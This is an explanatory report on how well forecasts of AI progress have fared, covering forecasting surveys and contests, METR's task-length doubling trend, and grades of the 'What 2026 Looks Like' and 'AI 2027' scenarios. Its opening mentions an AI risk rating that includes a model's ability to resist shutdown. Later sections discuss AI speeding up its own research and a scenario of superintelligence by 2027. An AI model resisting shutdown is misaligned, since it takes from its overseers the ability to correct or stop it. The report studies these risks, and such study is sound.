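The question about autonomy was the most relevant to agents. OpenAI's 2023 framework for dangerous capabilities rated models from low to critical on "model autonomy", which included the ability to improve themselves or resist shutdown. Less than two weeks after the survey closed, OpenAI gave o3-mini a medium rating. The median forecast of 65% therefore had a good Brier score of 0.12, but it was made only weeks ahead, and the question was about OpenAI's own judgment of its model.

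Other questions relied on the same framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025. OpenAI also stopped rating persuasion, so the question on persuasion had no answer. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question on chemical, biological and nuclear risks would also be void, because OpenAI now measured these risks differently. The final analysis instead counted it as a yes, which made the median forecast of 30% a miss.

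### Short and long timelines did equally well

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict faster progress on the benchmarks, but they were no more accurate than the rest. Their mean score on those questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people who expected HLMI later (higher is better). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland notes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that the group's 2030 date for HLMI is also about right. The tie between the two groups is a good reason not to draw that conclusion. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about how much the scores matter. Epoch AI cites the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that HLMI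 is decades away. A one-year contest can't settle that disagreement because it tests only their views on benchmark scores.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On average across the seven numerical questions, 77% of these ranges contained it, from 87% on SWE-Bench Verified to 58% on revenue. The average is close to 80%, which suggests good calibration, but it rests on only seven outcomes, and a single surprise such as revenue makes many people wrong at once. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises a far larger analysis, of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

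### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

Forecasters had done much worse in earlier contests. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

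| Benchmark, June 2022 | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image recognition under deliberate attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, models had almost reached the level the forecasters expected for 2025. Google published the top MATH result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. If Google had waited a day, the forecasters would have looked far more accurate.

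The contest's design may partly explain the forecasters' errors. The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit, and the group gave only about a 25% chance of a MATH score above 50.3% by 2026.

Forecasters who had learned from the first year did better in the second. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, graded predictions he had published in July 2022 for June 2023. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed on MMLU by a wide margin. Steinhardt had also listed the technical advances he expected, so he could check his reasoning.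 He had identified most of the sources of progress but had forgotten that companies would train future models on more data.

Some of the people best able to forecast these scores had to stay out. In a comment on the post, one entrant reported skipping the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Companies often know a model's scores long before they release it, so a forecasting contest partly tests how well outsiders can guess what insiders already know.

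The rules for MATH also excluded calculators and code. The best eligible score in June 2023 was 69.6%, while a paper published that August reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could run programs. The restriction suited a test of mathematical reasoning, but agents use tools, so the official score understated what an agent built on the same model could do.

### Superforecasters against domain experts

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought them together with domain experts between June and October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity and debate their disagreements. It had 169 participants and 172 questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong…*, the organisers scored the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.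 The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened in AI.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

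The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% around the time they answered. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

The experts may also have benefited from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right for AI. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about clean energy, and that made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They overestimated carbon capture from the air by a factor of 60, and the superforecasters overestimated it by a factor of 32.

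Across all scored questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have predicted AI benchmarks very poorly. Extrapolating the trend is harder to dismiss, because even the median of all participants' forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, failed to beat it.

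The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust. They found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

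### Who chooses the questions

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Half credit for partial hits raises the success rate to 57%. The predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and the success rate depends heavily on how bold they are. The authors say they prefer to predict unlikely events, since they could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

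The authors also grade their own forecasts. This mattered little when there were at most two partial hits a year, but the forecasts from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Those forecasts score 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. One of the partial hits was a prediction that opposition to data centres would sweep the US and sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition had become a campaign issue, but the elections had not yet taken place when the authors graded the prediction.

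Few of the forecasts that the *State of AI Report* discusses in detail concern agents. In 2024 it predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an "AI Scientist". Its *The Calls We Got Right* counts this as a hit because of the workshop paper by Sakana AI's system. The prediction succeeded only because it included workshops, and the same paper would not have met the stricter standard in AI Impacts' survey. The *State of AI Report* also predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall as companies struggled to find a market, which it calls its worst recent miss.

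The results of contests with outside entrants also depend on who writes the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that forecasting platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, and that researchers narrow the selection further when they keep only questions they can resolve. For agents, this selection favours questions about benchmark scores over questions such as how often a company lets an agent finish a job without supervision. AI Digest also asked about revenue and public concern, and respondents predicted those less accurately than most benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

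Rankings can mislead too, because they reward gambling. Suppose every question in a contest depends on whether AI progress is fast, and the chance of that is 50%. A careful entrant answers 50% to everything and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who answers 90% scores 0.01 if progress is fast and 0.81 if it is slow. The gambler's expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but the gambler beats the careful entrant half the time. With hundreds of entrants, some of the top scorers will have bet on the right scenario by luck, so a high rank in one year is limited evidence of how someone will do the next. Cotra, for example, came third in the 2025 survey and retracted a forecast for 2026 within weeks.

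### Early results for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is less self-selected. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes it as having more than 330 experts, including computer scientists and economists, plus 60 superforecasters. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see whether individuals change their minds, which Armstrong and Sotala could not do with their collection of old predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated answers may help separate genuine updates from noise and identify who updates well.

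The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040. The ratings use a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These figures cover only people who answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. The two groups' forecasts have also moved closer together since the 2022 tournament, and superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do (medians of 2047 and 2050, if it arrives this century).

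Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel also forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate from March 2025. By the time of the survey, though, METR had measured a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach nearly six hours by the end of the year. The experts thus either expected progress to slow down or did not use the latest estimate.

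Other LEAP forecasts have also proved too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews several that he made as a panellist. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but they reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. That was again well above the average forecast, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the total passed $100 billion in July.

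This is good evidence that the panel underestimated progress on these measures, but an interim tally exaggerates the pattern, because forecasts that are too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd himself predicted that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, and he thinks this may prove too optimistic. He also notes that most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right so far.

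AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. One question was about METR's doubling time at the end of the year, and the prediction platform Manifold opened a matching market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In March, its traders gave a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is in that range, but it comes from the new TH2 tasks. Under the market's rules, a new suite counts only if it is a clear successor whose tasks are about as difficult as the old ones of the same length. Someone will have to judge whether TH2 qualifies, and that decision could determine which answer wins. METR's previous change of suite shifted the doubling time by 34 days, and most of the market's answer bands are only half a month wide.

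## Extrapolating the task-length trend

The LEAP panellists who expected an 80% horizon of about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 were in effect assuming a doubling time of seven months. A trend extrapolation makes that assumption explicit. If the best models' horizon is now H and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Rearranging the formula gives the wait until the horizon reaches a target:

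t = d × log₂(target/H)

For example, METR originally estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about 50 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 200 times as long, or about 7.65 doublings. At a doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months), those doublings would take 52 months, so an agent would succeed at half of month-long tasks in mid-2029.

### METR's projection for month-long tasks

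*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a revised version of METR's March 2025 paper, also gives mid-2029 as its central estimate for a one-month horizon. The paper uses a month partly because new employees take about that long to learn a job and start producing value. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up a job's context in the same way.

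The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, while its discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kwa and colleagues tested how far the date could move by altering the data 10,000 times in each of several ways, such as resampling the tasks or adding noise to the human times. The range is fairly narrow because these changes rarely produced a doubling time much longer than eight months. The range leaves out future changes in the growth rate and differences between the test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues say account for most of their uncertainty.

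They also calculated that if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued, AI agents would be able to complete month-long tasks in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in this estimate because only seven frontier models had come out in that period.

A small error in the doubling time can shift the projected date about as much as a large error in the starting point. If METR's horizons were ten times too high, the mid-2029 date would slip by about 23 months. Shortening the doubling time from 6.8 months to 4 would bring the date forward by 21 months, to September 2027.

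### How the projection has done so far

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR published both rates in July 2025, so later models are a fair test of them. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon on TH1.1 in late February 2025.

| Model | Months later | Predicted, 7-month doubling | Predicted, 4-month doubling | Measured (95% interval) |
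| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.7 h | 2.6 h | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 h | 4.8 h | 5.3 h (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 3.0 h | 6.7 h | 12 h (5.3–66) |

All three models did better than either rate predicted. For Opus 4.6, the seven-month prediction of 3 hours is below the interval, while the four-month prediction of 6.7 hours is inside it. Going from one hour to 12 in 11 months implies a doubling time of 3.1 months, but the ends of the interval correspond to 4.6 and 1.8 months. The result is strong evidence against a seven-month doubling time over this period, but it is consistent with a doubling time of either four months or two.

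The starting point is uncertain too. If Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its interval, seven-month doubling would give about 5.2 hours, just short of the interval for Opus 4.6. But that would require METR to have scored Sonnet much too low and Opus 4.6 much too high. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors tend to affect all models in the same direction, because a task suite that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's measured horizon. For the same reason, the three rows of the table are not independent tests.

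The change of task suite in January 2026 doesn't explain the fast growth either. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 56 minutes for Sonnet to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.8 months.

The four-month rate also fits the latest results that Faisal reported, which were a doubling time of 3.6 months and tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours, for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By November 2026, 21 months after Sonnet, task length would have reached 8 hours if it had doubled every seven months and 38 hours if it had doubled every four. However, "about a week" is a rough figure, and METR measured it on the longer TH2 tasks.

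If the best models are at 40 hours now, they need about two more doublings to reach a working month. They would get there in July 2027 at the most recent rate, or in early 2028 at the old seven-month rate. For METR's main forecast range to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen to more than nine months. METR's faster alternative forecast, which it trusted less, looks more accurate.

### Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts

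In 2025, Greenblatt had thought that progress might be much faster than the trend. That August, Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, since AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and attempting much larger training runs. Such progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. Going from Sonnet's 56 minutes to eight hours in six months would have required a doubling time of under two months.

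The companies did expand their training, but the best measured horizon, GPT-5's, was 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, about six months later than in the fast scenario. Greenblatt had called that scenario plausible without giving a probability, so we can't infer much about his calibration from the miss. Still, it shows that a convincing explanation of why progress should speed up can be right about the cause and greatly overstate the effect.

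When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. She reasoned that the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have been faster recently, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

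The result depended heavily on which years she used to estimate the growth rate. The table extrapolates results from METR's original task suite to the end of 2026, starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late November 2025.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
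| Since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |

Cotra's median was close to the result of extrapolating from models since 2023. But extrapolating from models since 2024 gave a result far above her 80th percentile, so a range of 15 to 40 hours was too narrow for someone unsure which period to trust.

Three weeks after the forecast, Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Cotra gave more weight to the tasks it could do than to its 12-hour horizon, which she did not take literally because the task suite was nearly saturated. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Working from very precise specifications, agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months. In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

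Going from 12 hours to 100 in just under 11 months requires a doubling time of about 3.5 months, almost exactly the rate METR found in November. But the revised forecast now looks too high. If the horizon was about 40 hours on 20 November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of December, roughly twice the January median and half the March figure. That would make the January forecast too low by about four months of progress and the March forecast too high by at least three.

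The revision probably overshot because it started from an unusually high measurement. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was nearer 7 hours, as some of Barry's corrections suggest, the same growth rate gives about 60 hours by the end of the year. Forecasters should adjust only part of the way towards a single noisy result. The final result could still change, since METR changed its tasks and its figures may not include some of the newest models.

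### Whether the doubling time will stay constant

Forecasters who agree about the current doubling time can still disagree about what happens next. METR fits an exponential, in which the doubling time never changes. For models released up to March 2025, this fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity by a fixed date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because without any sign of slowing in the data, small changes in the early points can produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

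Other forecasters expect growth to be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One reason is that AI may speed up AI research. Another is that, as Kwa and colleagues note, artificial general intelligence could in principle have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects AI to handle tasks of any length must expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually.

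A third view is that the recent faster growth is temporary. Companies at first used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could multiply that amount several times within a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total. On this view, the doubling time should return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

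These views can fit the same data but lead to very different forecasts. The table shows an illustrative curve for each, starting from a task length of one hour in late February 2025.

| Doubling time | Early February 2026 | November 2026 | Month-long tasks (167 h) | Year-long tasks (2,000 h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 4 months | 6.7 h | 38 h | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.8 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 5.5 h | 44 h | April 2027 | November 2027 |
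| 4 months until November 2026, then 7 | 6.7 h | 38 h | February 2028 | March 2030 |

In the second row, the doublings take 4.8 months, then 4.3, then 3.9, and so on. They add up to 4.8/(1 − 0.9), or 48 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in February 2029. No measurement so far rules out any of these curves, but their predicted dates for year-long tasks differ by more than two years.

Early results went against the strongest versions of faster-than-exponential growth. *AI 2027* included a graph, later found to contain an error, on which the 80% horizon reached about four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, after a commenter named tdo posted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, another commenter called it strong evidence against such a curve. The forecast for the end of 2025 did prove too high. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour in February 2026, and METR's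 figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May was still only 3.1 hours.

But the single exponential that METR fitted in 2025 failed too, because growth had already sped up. Some of that speedup may come from using task length as the measure. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Sonnet in early 2025, so the horizon could rise quickly then without much real progress. This can't explain the later rise from one hour to 12, because difficulty increases steadily with length in that range.

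Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data there and could have missed one. This pattern supports the idea that training caused the acceleration, but not that the acceleration is about to end. METR still measured a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, so the predicted slowdown has not appeared, though those who expected it in 2027 could still be right.

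The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks that AI's contribution to AI research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt, who had taken seriously a scenario that was too fast in 2025, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which was too low.

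Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case relies largely on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the case is stronger when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

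The growth of time horizons doesn't yet show a similar doubling of speed. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 89 days on TH1.1, and the November estimate was 3.6 months (about 110 days). The estimates use different task suites, so they don't prove that growth slowed, but they also don't support the claim that doubling times are getting shorter.

Some forecasters estimate a model's horizon from its score on a benchmark index. Naam cites one such estimate, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. OpenAI found a horizon of about 12 minutes in its own research work, and Google's figure is about 9 minutes, so the estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from converting index scores into horizons, because METR measured 3.1 hours in May, and extending that at a 3.6-month doubling time gives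 only about six to eight hours by September. That is still at least thirty times OpenAI's figure, so extrapolating METR's curve is a poor way to predict how much of a researcher's ordinary work an agent can finish.

### When long tasks can be split up

Cotra has a different worry about forecasts of very long horizons. She doubts that task length will still be a meaningful measure once tasks last several weeks, because people can usually divide long projects into shorter ones.

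Debugging one failing test might take a person an hour, and splitting the work among several people would only slow it down, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. Writing a simple browser game takes about a day. Two people could divide it, but the game logic and the graphics affect each other so much that one person would probably finish sooner. A month-long project is easier to divide. One person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds its stock system, and a written plan helps both. Projects that take years of work nearly always consist of smaller pieces.

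If every long project could be divided cleanly, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could work on software projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and written records would replace any single worker's memory. The horizon could then jump from weeks to years without any improvement in the underlying model. Nobody could have predicted this faster-than-exponential growth from the earlier measurements.

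Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, including things nobody writes down. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that workers don't need that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than a human team would, so she thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. In March 2026 she was unsure how far it would go over the next several months.

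METR does not count a thousand separate mathematics problems as one long task. This rule is harder to apply to building an online shop, whose parts are mostly separate but have to work together. As tasks get longer, more of them will be borderline, and METR's decisions about which to include will affect the measured horizon.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large human team instead of one person. A project that takes one person a year but ten people six weeks would then count as a six-week task. The current horizons can't be converted directly to this unit, because METR's human times come from people working alone.

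## Detailed scenarios checked against events

Extrapolating task length can give a date for agents that do month-long jobs, but it doesn't cover who will use them, what they will cost or how governments will react. A scenario puts all of this into one dated story that people can later compare with events. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, said his team had found no good scenario that tried to follow AI progress all the way through.

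### How a scenario works as a forecast

The best-known scenarios about agents come from Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) alone and later led the team behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the 2021 scenario, he complained that most authors start from an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. He wrote one year at a time, working out what would plausibly follow from the year before. The *AI 2027* team used the same method over shorter periods, and when they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again.

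A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario makes 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, about 16 should come true, but the chance that all 20 do is only about 1%. Kokotajlo made the same point when Collier asked him to look back at the 2021 essay (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026). He still finds the exercise useful because spelling out every step can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed.

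Picking the most likely next step each time also tends to make a scenario's timeline too short. Suppose five developments must happen in sequence, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking 18. Six months is the most likely duration for each, so the scenario ends after 30 months. But the chance that all five take six months is only 8% (0.6⁵), and the median total is 54 months.

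### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published the essay in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He called agents "bureaucracies", meaning several copies of a language model that call on one another, check one another's work and write notes to themselves.

| Claim about agents or assistants | Year in the essay | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bureaucracies do impressive things but fail too often on most tasks | 2024 | Broadly right |
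| Long streams of notes wander off and end in gibberish | 2024 | Too pessimistic by September, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 |
| Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Broadly right |
| Agents use computers, browse the web and run for long periods | 2025 | Right |
| They learn to do so partly by playing games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Wrong |
| The age of the AI assistant begins | 2026 | Right, in Kokotajlo's view |
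| Assistants play video games with their users | 2026 | Wrong as a common product |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | 2026 | Too low; more than a billion do |

Kokotajlo was right about when useful agents would arrive, but he expected companies to train them on games, and they used coding, mathematics and web-research problems instead. He told Collier that he should also have done some simple arithmetic on the business case. Processing a game's images takes a lot of computing power, and few customers would pay more for an assistant that plays Minecraft.

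His forecasts about society were less accurate. He expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate systems for different political groups, which didn't happen. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims for the years 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous and seven wrong. The fully right share fell with lead time, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. These figures are rough because the grader spent about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. One claim was simply that hype was building. The grader thought the original essay was especially wrong to say that chatbot hype would fade in 2024, while a commenter thought that claim was exactly right.

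The essay's fame also makes its success look more significant than it is. If 50 people had written such essays in 2021, each with a 5% chance of doing this well, two or three would have succeeded, and people would remember those. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's method because it had a large audience before anyone knew the outcome.

### What AI 2027 claimed about agents

*AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 and, from late 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI takes over all of the company's coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their "best guess" and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Co-author Scott Alexander had already made this point at the launch, in *Introducing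 AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was by then 2028, and Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

The scenario described companies in mid-2025 advertising agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, and that would ask before buying anything. Few people would use them regularly. Coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat and make substantial code changes on their own, sometimes saving days of work. They would still be unreliable, and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

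Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026 and judged nearly all of this correct. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and demonstrated it booking a trip, but struggled to get people to use it regularly. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September. The main miss was that people didn't use workplace chat much to instruct agents.

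The lead times were only a few months, and some of the products already existed in early form. For example, OpenAI had launched Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025. The prediction that coding agents would succeed while personal assistants struggled was more informative, because companies were promoting both.

In the scenario for late 2025, OpenBrain had a model that was "great at helping with AI research" and a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that real models helped a lot with coding but less with other parts of research. They estimated the top American company's lead at zero to two months. A reader pointed out that they hadn't said which company was ahead, so nobody else could check that figure.

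### How the numbers compared

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best SWE-Bench Verified score by mid-2025, from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion, from $300 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the best score rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace. It still hadn't reached 85% by the end of the year. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, so the slower benchmark progress didn't mean that customers found the agents less valuable than expected.

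The grade for time horizons depends on which curve represents the scenario. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace predicted by the originally published graph of the 80% horizon, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared progress with a central run of their April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, and found a pace of 1.04 times the prediction. The second curve better reflects what the model implied, but the first is the one readers saw in April 2025.

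The choice of curve matters even more for 2026. The central run puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. In the authors' newer model, a path that reaches the same milestones on the same dates puts it at about a year of work, roughly 17 times as long. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, which would grow to about 14 hours by the end of December with a doubling time of 3.6 months. At the same rate, even the 26.7 hours that Naam cites for September would reach only about 58. Measured horizons were about on pace with the scenario at the end of 2025, but they will probably be well behind it a year later because the predicted curve gets steeper.

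Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI companies' own software research, was also well behind pace. The AI Futures Project explains that it overestimated uplift in early 2025 because METR had not yet published its first experiment on programmers' productivity. Suppose the project believed that uplift was 10% in April 2025 and would reach 30% by December, but later concluded that it was zero in April and 13% in December. Uplift would have grown by 13 of the predicted 20 points, a pace of 0.65. Measured from the original 10% estimate, however, it would have grown by only three points, a pace of 0.15. The low grade is therefore stronger evidence that the project misjudged the starting level than that uplift grew slowly.

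### How the averaging changes the headline

Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. They averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

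An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the seven computing predictions average a pace of 0.95, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, average 0.575.

- Counting each prediction equally gives (7 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.575)/15 = 0.75.
- Counting each category equally gives (0.95 + 4 × 0.575)/5 = 0.65.

Weighting by category makes sense for a forecast about agents. The authors were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would buy than about what AI could do with it, and seven predictions about computing purchases shouldn't dominate the result. But the categories are also a choice, and splitting or merging them would change the result again.

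In July 2026 the authors raised the figure to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. The later figures are not directly comparable with the first. For the August grading, the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-Bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Replacing old predictions with newer ones is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but a full record of the scenario's accuracy should include the old misses.

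The authors use the pace to revise their dates. They count 1.75 years from April 2025 to the beginning of 2027, the scenario's date for Automated Coder (AC), and divide that by the multiplier.

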